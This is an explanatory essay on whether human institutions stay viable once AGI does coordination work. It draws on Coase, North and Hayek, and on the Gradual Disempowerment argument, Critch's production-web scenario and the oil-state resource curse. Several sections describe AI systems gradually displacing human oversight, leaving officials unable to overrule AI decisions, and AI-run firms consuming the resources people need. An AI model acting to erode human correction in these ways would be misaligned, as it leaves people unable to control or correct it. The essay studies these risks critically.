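# Human institutions after AGI: whether they remain viable when AI does the work of coordination

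## What institutions do, and what it would mean for AI to take over their work

Companies, markets, courts, governments and treaties exist largely so that people who do not know or trust one another can still act together. So far, people have done the work this requires: clerks keep registers, managers assign tasks, inspectors check that parties do what they promised, and judges hear complaints when they do not. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, could do this work too. The term "post-AGI" refers to the period after such AI is in wide use. Whether human institutions would remain viable in that period is an open question, and the tools for thinking about it come mostly from economists who were not considering AGI.

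### Rules, players and coordination work

Institutions are usually defined, following the economic historian Douglass North, as "the rules of the game in a society", meaning the constraints that people devise to shape their dealings with each other. In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, North includes formal rules such as statutes and constitutions, conventions, personal codes of conduct, and the ways people enforce them all. In *Institutions* (1991), he says their purpose is to create order and reduce uncertainty in exchange. He distinguishes institutions from organisations such as firms, political parties and schools, which are the players in the game. The rules shape which organisations form and which skills they find worth acquiring.

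In the looser, ordinary sense, an institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that lets people predict and rely on one another's conduct. Courts, firms and markets are all institutions in this sense. It is more useful for thinking about AI, which could both apply the rules and act under them.

Running an institution takes coordination work: finding partners, sharing information, bargaining, deciding, monitoring, enforcing and settling disputes. A couple who want to build a house, for example, need this work done as well as the construction itself. They have to find an architect, a builder and a lender, and give them information such as a soil survey and proof of income. They bargain over the price and over who pays if the digger hits rock. The town's planning office decides whether a house may be built on the plot. Once work starts, an inspector checks the foundations before the concrete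 hides them, and the lender monitors progress by releasing the loan in stages. If the builder leaves the roof unfinished, the couple enforce the contract by holding back the last payment. If the builder replies that the couple changed the plans in March, an arbitrator or a court settles the dispute.

The couple did not create the land registry, the building code, the standard form of contract or the court. A society's coordination infrastructure consists of shared institutions and tools like these, which people use to do coordination work.

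Economists use the term transaction costs for what it costs to find a partner, agree on terms and see that both sides keep them. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase, who in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988) quotes his own earlier list of what a market deal requires, from finding someone to deal with, through negotiating and drawing up a contract, to checking that the other side keeps to it. North puts the transaction sector of the American economy at 45 percent of gross national product in 1970, counting only the costs that pass through a market. That figure is more than fifty years old, but it gives an idea of how much of a modern economy consists of work that AI could take over without automating physical production.

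North also explains why transactions cost so much. Checking what you are buying is expensive. For example, the couple cannot see whether the insulation behind the plasterboard is the kind they paid for. Strangers need longer contracts than neighbours do, because friendship and repeat business don't hold them back from cheating. Enforcement needs a reasonably impartial third party, and many countries have struggled to build impartial courts. Beliefs matter as well, since people who think the rules are fair will often keep them when nobody is looking. However, North writes that where measurement and enforcement are cheap, it makes very little difference whether people believe the rules are fair. He was writing about contracts between people, but if AI inspectors made checking almost free, his reasoning would imply that institutions could run smoothly with much less consent than they need today.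 That would lower costs, but it would also remove one reason for keeping the rules fair.

### Why firms exist, and what prices carry

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that a workman moves from one department of a company to another because someone orders him to, not because prices have changed. Economists of the 1930s often described an economy that runs itself, with prices directing labour and materials to wherever buyers want them most. That description fails inside a company, and it doesn't explain why anyone gives orders if prices coordinate so well.

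Coase's answer was that using prices has costs. The couple could hire a bricklayer, a plumber, an electrician and a roofer separately, but they would have to find out the going rate for each, agree a contract with each, and bargain again whenever one of them held up another. A building firm replaces most of those contracts with a single kind, in which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits in return for a wage. The details can then be decided as the job proceeds, which is useful because nobody can specify in January everything a plumber should do in June. The firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market. AI could lower the cost of both, so the theory alone does not predict whether companies would grow or shrink.

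Markets need institutions too. Coase recalls that the organisers of medieval English fairs, who held a franchise from the king, provided security and ran a court at the fair for traders' disputes. Modern stock exchanges regulate trading hours, settlement and much else, and can exclude traders who break the rules. Coase takes these regulations as a sign that anything close to perfect competition normally needs an intricate set of rules. So even when a matter is left to the market, somebody still has to write and enforce the market's rules, whether the traders are people or machines.

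In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) explains what prices contribute. He argues that the hard part of running an economy is that no one person ever has all the relevant facts. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. In his example, a tin mine closes or someone discovers a new use for tin. The price rises, and users of tin economise without knowing which of the two has happened. Makers of substitutes then adjust, and so do the makers of substitutes for those substitutes, although hardly any of them know the original cause. Likewise, when the price of timber rises, the couple's builder needs to know the new price but not the reason for it.

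More computing power does not by itself answer Hayek's objection to central planning, even if a sufficiently capable AI resembles the single mind he thought impossible. He granted that a planner who had all the data would face only a problem of logic. He objected that the data never arrive, because statistics leave out the differences of place and quality that decisions depend on. An AI planner working from the same statistics would have the same trouble. But AI might change how knowledge travels. Hayek framed the choice as one between bringing scattered knowledge to a central authority and giving individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. AI systems that read every site diary and delivery note could bring far more knowledge to a centre than statistics ever did, while systems that advise each buyer and seller could make a centre less necessary. On Hayek's argument,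 the contest between planning and markets depends on which makes better use of scattered knowledge, but the argument does not settle which of these two uses of AI will improve faster.

### Tool, delegate, decision-maker

AI can take on different amounts of coordination work. In the planning office, an officer might use it as a tool to compare the couple's drawings with the building code and list the doubtful points. The officer still makes the decision, signs it and is responsible for the result.

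An AI delegate negotiates or decides on behalf of a particular person or organisation. The couple's delegate might ask forty builders for quotes and haggle with the builders' own delegates. It would act within limits the couple set, roughly as Coase's employee follows directions within limits. If it does badly, they can dismiss it.

An AI decision-maker holds the official's position and grants or refuses the permit itself. Its decision binds the couple, the neighbours and the builder, even though none of them chose it to act for them.

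Real arrangements shift between these. An officer who has to sign two hundred recommendations a day, with no time to open the drawings, is nominally using a tool but has in practice given up the decision. Delegates can also collectively produce an outcome nobody chose. If nearly every buyer and builder uses one, the delegates' habits will set the usual terms for a house, and a couple who would rather bargain in person may find nobody to bargain with. Looking at who could in practice have decided otherwise is more informative than looking at who signed the permit.

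### Three tests of viability

An institution is viable if it still does its job, if people can still correct it, and if it still serves their interests. These are separate conditions, and each needs its own evidence.

Suppose the town lets an AI system decide building permits. Decisions that used to take four months now take an hour, and the houses it approves are sound, so the office does its job well. Then the system starts refusing houses on one hillside because of an error in a flood map. The couple appeal, and a second copy of the system hears the appeal using the same map. The office still handles almost every application well, but it fails the test of correction because the last officer who knew how to overrule the system has retired. The old office was far too slow, but it passed that test because voters could replace the council and the council could replace the head of planning.

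An institution can pass both of the other tests and still fail to serve people's interests. Suppose a town uses a fast and accurate system that the council can adjust at any time, but the council does whatever one large developer asks. The people who need houses then can't correct the system. North gives a general reason to expect such cases. Participants try to organise an economy to benefit themselves, and nothing guarantees that the result benefits anyone else. He writes that organisations will invest in becoming better pirates if piracy brings the highest returns.

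He also argues that, since nobody knows the right answers in advance, a society needs institutions that encourage trials and eliminate errors. On this view, an institution that has lost the means of finding its mistakes is already in some danger, even if it works well today.

The tests help show where two groups disagree about AI. Some people worry about gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step and humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. They expect institutions to keep doing their jobs after people have lost the power to correct them. People who hope for better coordination start from the fact that many institutions do their jobs badly now. The thirty households on the couple's road might all gain from a shared drain but never build it, because getting everyone to agree takes more effort than the drain is worth. Easier bargaining could change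 that. Both groups may be right about the same institution, which is the main reason not to combine the tests into a single score.

### AI agents at the end of 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with little supervision. At the end of 2026 such agents are strong at tasks whose results a computer can check and weaker at tasks whose results a person has to judge. The best-known measure of their progress is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast progress that is also becoming harder to measure, with poorer results on more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's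 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier that month METR had estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that even there researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Naam's more critical *The Most Important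 Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than time-horizon charts imply, and that the gap is growing. All this evidence concerns software and research, so it bears only indirectly on coordination work. Checking an invoice against a contract resembles the tasks agents do well, while deciding whether a builder's delay was reasonable is closer to those they still do badly.

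### How the question became a research subject

Researchers began holding workshops specifically on this question in 2025. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit ran the first, "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", on 14 July, and Schaeffer (2025) published notes on it in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (ICML is a large machine-learning conference). The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked whether global coordination problems could be solved just by aligning single AIs to single humans, so that each AI does what its person wants. In one exchange, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell answered with a game-theoretic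 argument that citizens' welfare can survive when only two states compete. According to the organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the best plan on offer was still basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". A second workshop, held in San Diego on 3 December 2025, covered economics, culture and governance on the assumption that people will be able to control or align advanced AI. On 26 April 2026 ICLR, another machine-learning conference, hosted a narrower workshop in Rio de Janeiro. P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* asked which research stays relevant once AGI is widely available, although P-AGI's *Call For Papers* also invited work on governance and labour markets. A third Civilizational Equilibria workshop was planned for Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed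 talks on statecraft and on "Coasian Bargaining at Scale", and asked how political systems can adapt to a world in which humans are no longer necessary.

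## The argument that institutions serve people only while they need them

Six months before the first of those workshops, its four organisers and two co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). They claim that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because these systems can't run without people. Once AI can do the work, that reason goes away. People could then gradually lose power even if no AI system ever rebels or tries to seize it.

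Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for the degree to which a system, whether an AI or a whole economy, gives people what they want. They think societies stay aligned in two ways. Explicit control is what people do deliberately to steer a system, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the system's need for people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, whether or not it holds elections. They say implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

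### The premises, and which of them are forecasts

The paper sets out its case as six claims. With the addition of a step about competition, which the paper defends separately, the argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so because people steer them deliberately and because they depend on human work and thought.
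3. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and competition will push companies, governments and individuals to use it.
4. As these systems come to depend less on people, both explicit control and implicit alignment will weaken.
5. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
6. The systems influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one will tend to spread to the others.

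The argument's conclusion is that people will probably permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes and, in the worst case, to keep themselves alive.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the past and present, so historians and economists can test them. Premises 3 to 6 are forecasts. Nobody has observed an economy that doesn't need human labour, and the paper contains no experiment. The version Kulveit and colleagues published at ICML in 2025 is a position paper, which argues for a view. The probabilities people attach to the argument are personal estimates. When discussing the paper with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025, co-author Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent.

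The conclusion also combines two predictions, that people will lose their influence and that they won't get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates them, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. It notes that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment.

### Economy, culture and state

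Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and labour has received around 60 percent of GDP for over a century. People therefore produce much of what is sold and buy most of it, so a company usually has to sell something people want. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Nobody between the farm and the café needs to care about the customer, because she can pay, mainly with money she earns by working. If AI does her work, her wages stop, and companies have less reason to produce what she likes. Going on strike wouldn't help her either, since her employer could manage without the strikers.

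Earlier machines took over particular tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for that other work too. A company that waits for a human manager to approve each decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Training a person takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but have few such duties towards AI. And when students expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes employers turn to AI sooner.

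The early stages could look reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might also stay rich through shares or state payments while their role in spending and decisions shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

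The part about culture is more speculative. It treats beliefs, customs and works of art as competing to spread, which until now they could do only through people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and consume most cultural material, a harmful idea might no longer need a healthy human community to spread. Kulveit and colleagues offer one early example, the moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. They acknowledge that the harm was small. Sydney also spread because people found it fascinating, so it is only weak evidence that culture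 can spread without a human audience.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and officials. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. It restrains dictators too, because a police force can refuse to fire on a crowd. They cite states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent for a state that needs its citizens less. A government with advanced AI could draw its income from AI companies, predict unrest before it starts and send machines to deal with it. Elections might continue, but the winners would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Such a state might have less crime and petty corruption than any today, but its citizens would have no way to correct it.

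### How a loss in one system reaches the others

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state could protect people from a failing economy, or that a healthy culture could protect them from a failing state. One reason is that influence between these systems can work against people as easily as for them. For example, tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both legislation and public attitudes.

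A rescue can also move the weakness somewhere else. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Citizens who used to fund the state now live on its payments, so they lose their economic leverage over the government and it gains leverage over them. Similarly, a state powerful enough to protect its citizens from manipulative AI content is powerful enough to decide what they may read. Rescues may still work, but a basic income would need some separate protection for its recipients' political rights.

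### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described the economic part of this process in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A "multipolar" world has many powerful AI systems or AI-equipped states, none of them dominant. In Critch's main story, companies buy software to assist their managers and find that it can manage the staff by itself. Firms that automate make deals faster, so their competitors have to follow. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities start to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Consumer goods become so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and the web uses up the farmland and drinking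 water that humans need.

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand fuller reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and the stricter countries give way or fall behind. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system won't be enough, and that someone must also reduce the competitive pressure that drives the process.

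These stories are invented, so their common ending is evidence only of what Critch finds plausible. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of an additional 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. Their main addition to the 2021 account is an explanation of why culture and the state might fail to stop the companies.

### Sahoo's model of a government that forgets how to govern

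Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to show how a government would lose the ability to correct its own course. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, hidden risks. Sahoo describes three mechanisms that make it worse:

- Salience capture: AI systems that compete for attention promote whatever is most dramatic, and officials respond to that instead of to what matters most.
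- Capacity cascade: money and analysts go to one emergency after another, the people who could have foreseen the next one leave, and eventually nobody can challenge what the AI recommends.
- Value lock-in: the AI systems go on applying the values that people gave them at the start, although people's views have since changed.

The heart of the model is an equation for human capacity C, the ability of an institution to contest and change AI recommendations:

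C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αU(t))

D is the share of decisions that people hand to AI without deliberating, and U is 1 in a year when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If people delegate every decision and never use their own judgement, capacity falls by 17 percent a year, leaving less than 4 percent after 18 years. Another equation makes delegation grow as capacity falls. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after about 18 years. Common safeguards, such as a register in which people can contest decisions, delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term work delay it to about 38.

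The simulations support the disempowerment argument less than the figures suggest. Because δ, α and D are never negative, capacity (C) can never rise from one year to the next, and steady delegation must eventually bring it close to zero. The equation omits recruitment, training and public scandals. Sahoo has therefore assumed the decline, and the simulation only calculates how long it takes. The rates are also doubtful. One of the sources for how quickly unused skills fade is a psychology paper titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory".

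The capacity cascade is a useful idea even without the numbers, because it explains how a right of appeal can formally remain after the last person able to hear an appeal has left. Sahoo also warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which a complaints register reassures the public even though the auditors are AI systems and hardly any complaints succeed. Researchers could look for both in real offices. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations, and how long experts on prevention stay in their posts compared with staff in emergency agencies.

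### Objections and replies

**Votes and property.** *How to Count AIs (2026)*, a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. They will also own property, including shares in the AI companies. If votes and property keep their force when nobody needs human labour, premise 4 is false. Retired people are some evidence that this could happen, since the state no longer needs their work, yet they vote, own homes and receive pensions. However, they live among workers who expect to grow old, so their position doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody worked.

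Duvenaud told Wiblin that voters will probably keep electing politicians who promise to protect human jobs, but that those politicians will find no workable way to do it without their country falling behind others. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it circular to steer AI agents with rules and institutions that AI agents themselves construct. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) asks who would enforce laws that protect humans from much more capable AI. The enforcer would have to be either another AI, which would need to care about humans, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment, so the law helps only if somebody has already solved the alignment problem for the enforcer.

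Duvenaud's example for property is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't collect a small rent forever. This is a large concession, because a small share of a vastly bigger economy could keep everyone in comfort. His example is therefore better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

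**Aligned delegates.** People who lose their jobs might still have an AI delegate that bargains, lobbies and votes shares for them. Kulveit and colleagues list such delegates among their possible remedies. If the delegates succeeded, premise 4 would be false, because people would keep their influence without doing the work. Such delegates are also a problem for Critch's story. If every company's AI did what the shareholders wanted, it is hard to see why the company would use up the water they drink.

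One reply is that each shareholder might prefer a slower and safer economy but would lose money by slowing down alone. Each AI can follow its instructions faithfully while the system as a whole drifts away from what people want. Duvenaud also doubts that citizens would get the best delegates, because a government would be reluctant to let the public have AI capable of organising a coup. The first reply is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the delegates couldn't agree to slow down together, when people hope that delegates will make such bargaining easy. The point about access seems stronger, since a delegate is little use against an opponent with a much better one.

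**Comparative advantage.** Economists have a standard reason to reject premise 3, that AI will replace people in almost every role. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can concentrate on its most valuable work and pay the other to do the rest. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draw ten house plans or check 100 invoices, while a clerk can draw one plan or check 50 invoices. While AI time is scarce, it makes sense to have the AI draw plans and pay the clerk to check invoices.

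The price of AI time limits what the clerk can earn. An hour of the clerk's time replaces half an hour of AI time, so no employer will pay more for it than that half hour costs. If AI time costs $40 an hour because so much other valuable work is waiting, the clerk can earn up to $20 an hour. If companies keep adding copies until the price falls to $1, the clerk can earn at most 50 cents. Human wages for work that AI can do therefore depend on how scarce computing power remains. Duvenaud's objection to the comparative advantage argument concerns transaction costs. He expects people to seem so slow and unreliable that involving them in a fast automated process would look irresponsible. In Coase's terms, the clerk gets the job only if the employer saves more than it costs to deal with a human being. Comparative advantage is thus a good reason to expect that some paid work will exist, but a poor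 reason to expect that it will pay enough to live on or give workers much leverage.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They think the pace depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories, for example, took decades to exploit electricity because they had to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many human jobs to shift towards controlling AI. If they are right, premise 3 is too strong, because the people who control the AI are still necessary. Naam's doubts about how well agents do in real work would be consistent with slow adoption.

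A slow transition is compatible with the rest of the argument, though. Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden jump in capability, and a government that comes to need its citizens less over sixty years ends up just as independent of them. The extra time helps if institutions use it, because people would keep their bargaining power for longer and could secure legal protections while governments still need their work. Present adoption rates can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about whether people would stay in control of AI once another AI could do the controlling more cheaply.

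**People would notice and stop it.** Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any conflict or meaningful opposition, and that all the feedback in their account makes matters worse. He expects people to organise against AI, perhaps before it displaces them. The expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. This is an objection to premise 6, that losses spread from one system to the next, and to the claim that the losses would be permanent.

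Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people would "not necessarily" notice the process and coordinate to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend part of that profit on influencing politics and public opinion. Duvenaud adds that people can see a disaster such as a world war coming and still fail to prevent it.

Jedlička is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether the systems could keep one another in check. But they don't estimate how strong resistance would be, so they can't show that it would fail. Resistance could also end badly. Duvenaud predicts that governments would restrict civil liberties because millions of unemployed citizens would have the time to protest. Jedlička concludes that events could branch or reverse, which makes disempowerment less certain but doesn't rule it out. Kulveit and colleagues also believe that people can still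 intervene.

### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Measurements could eventually show whether some of these forecasts are right, but so far there are only proposals and a few partial studies. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that no widely accepted metrics exist. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that the concept still needs a formal definition, even for military systems.

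Moon and Boudreaux propose counting the groups that are just large enough to force a decision. If any three of the five councillors on a planning committee can approve a permit, there are ten such groups, each with three members. If a new rule requires an AI system and any one councillor to agree, there are five groups, each with two members, and the AI belongs to all of them. If the AI can approve permits alone, there is only one group. Moon and Boudreaux regard a single group that decides everything as the end state of the process. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who is in the group as well as how many groups there are. Moon and Boudreaux also point out that AI can gain power without any change in the voting rules, by determining which options reach the councillors.

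Other projects track AI's growing role in society. Duvenaud told Wiblin about a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would measure how much agency people are losing. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard for indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and social life. One of the original co-authors collects warning signs in a *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, such as Albania's appointment of an AI system as a government minister. Kulveit and colleagues had suggested measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation.

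Many of these figures measure AI adoption, which can make people more powerful. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who have AI write all their code and may be getting more done as a result. It suggests testing whether human supervisors are "rubber-stamping" AI decisions by sending them cases they ought to reject. In the planning office, an auditor could add a house with no fire escape to the officer's two hundred daily recommendations and see whether she signs it. A commenter objected that such a test would miss other failures, such as an officer who spots the problem but stays silent for fear of legal liability. Still, the test measures whether people are exercising control, which adoption figures don't.

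*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers an index for a single person who takes advice from an AI, V(alone) − E[V(t)]. V(alone) is how well the person could have done without the adviser, and E[V(t)] is how well they can expect to do after relying on it until time t. A positive result means the advice has left them worse off, judged by the goals they had at the start. The formula leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes those goals.

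*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, studies real conversations with AI for signs of "situational disempowerment", in which a person comes away with a distorted picture of reality or makes value judgements that aren't really their own. Following an AI's advice doesn't count by itself. Sharma and colleagues distinguish situational disempowerment from the more permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict, but they suggest how the first could lead to the second. If teams of people and AI produce work that departs from what the people value, and still outcompete people who work without AI, more and more of the economy and culture would depart from human values even though humans were still taking part.

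## Oil states as evidence on governments that do not depend on their people

No state has yet run without human labour, but several have lived for decades on oil money that few of their citizens helped to earn. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect a government that lives on the profits of AI companies to behave like one that lives on oil. It would have its money whether or not its people were educated, employed or content, so it would stop investing in them. Oil states provide data that the argument about dependence on people otherwise lacks. Political scientists have studied them for half a century, although they still disagree about oil's effects.

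### From revenue to representation

Economists use the word rent for income well above what it costs to produce something. Oil that costs $10 a barrel to pump and sells for $70 yields a rent of $60 a barrel. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from such rents and little from taxing what its people earn.

Rentier-state theory explains why this should matter for politics. Suppose a government without oil spends $10 billion a year. It must collect the money from its citizens, which takes a tax office that knows what people earn and a public that mostly pays. Citizens can hide income or resist, so rulers have often had to offer them something in return, such as a parliament with a say over spending. If oil then starts to bring in $8 billion a year, the government needs only $2 billion from its citizens and can cut their taxes. People who pay little tax have little to withhold, and perhaps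 less interest in where the money goes. The government can spend some of the oil money on public jobs and cheap petrol to keep them content, and some on police to control them if they are not.

The step from low taxes to weak representation is the most doubtful. People who think of the oil as national property may care a great deal about where the money goes, even if they pay no tax.

Drago and Laine put more weight on investment. In *The Intelligence Curse* they write that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Schools, roads and honest courts make citizens more productive, so a government that taxes production gets some of its spending back. A government funded by oil gets back very little, so it has reason to build only what it needs to move the oil to port. This claim is separate from the one about representation,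 because a government could hold fair elections and still neglect its schools, or the reverse.

Drago and Laine would also conclude that the resource curse had begun if taxes on AI companies came to fund rich countries' budgets as oil funds those of oil states. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD (rich-country) government's revenue in 2022. But Norway, which is on their list too, is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so the share of revenue alone can't show that a country has the curse.

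### Does oil hinder democracy?

The best-known test is the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which has almost 4,000 citations according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a state's oil exports, relative to its economy, predicted how democratic it would be five years later, allowing for differences in income, religion and how democratic it already was. States that relied more on oil turned out less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. Ross found at least limited support for two explanations: that oil governments buy off opposition with low taxes and patronage, and that they spend more on security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he calculated that oil states were 50 percent more likely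 than other states to have autocratic rulers.

But comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it found oil, and whatever produced the monarchy might have kept it in place without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself over time, using data that go back as far as 1800. If oil causes dictatorship, a country should become less democratic as it comes to rely on oil, or at least democratize less than similar countries without it. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests, more reliance on oil and minerals went with more democracy.

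Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long series mixes two eras. Until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies dominated the oil trade and kept much of the profit. Then the producing states took over their oil industries and prices soared, so more of the profit went to governments. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil differ between the eras, they found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980 but not before.

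The reply is persuasive because rentier theory is about government revenue, and a government gets no revenue from its oil if a foreign company keeps the profit. But the evidence is thinner than it appears from the number of countries. The later era includes the end of the Cold War, when many dictatorships fell for reasons that had little to do with oil, so much of the result may come from one unusual episode. The result is also about dictatorships that failed to become democracies, so it gives more reason to expect AI revenue to keep existing dictators in power than to end elections in old democracies.

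### Norway, Oman and Alaska

Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, more than sixty years before it found oil. It also had an honest civil service, working courts and a press that scrutinised them. Its government put much of the oil money into a fund that, according to Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*, is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states with fairly strong democracies did not.

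Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle a great deal of extra money, but much weaker evidence about a democracy that could manage without its people's taxes or work. Oil provides about 30 percent of the government's revenue, and most of the rest has to come from taxes on people and businesses. The government has also always needed Norwegian teachers, nurses and engineers.

Oman, a Gulf monarchy, was not a democracy before it had oil. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, where an autocrat has likewise been in power since the 1970s. Both countries started out desperately poor, and between 1995 and 2014 both received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents. Under Sultan Qaboos, Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010.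 In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats the rulers faced. A ruler who fears a revolt has a reason to spend on welfare even if he doesn't need his subjects' taxes. If they are right, revenue alone doesn't predict whether a ruler will neglect his people. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who gives in to threats can go back to repression later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolts much less threatening. The second point seems stronger, since Oman's services have lasted for decades despite the risk described in the first. But it is a forecast about weapons and policing that evidence from oil states can't confirm.

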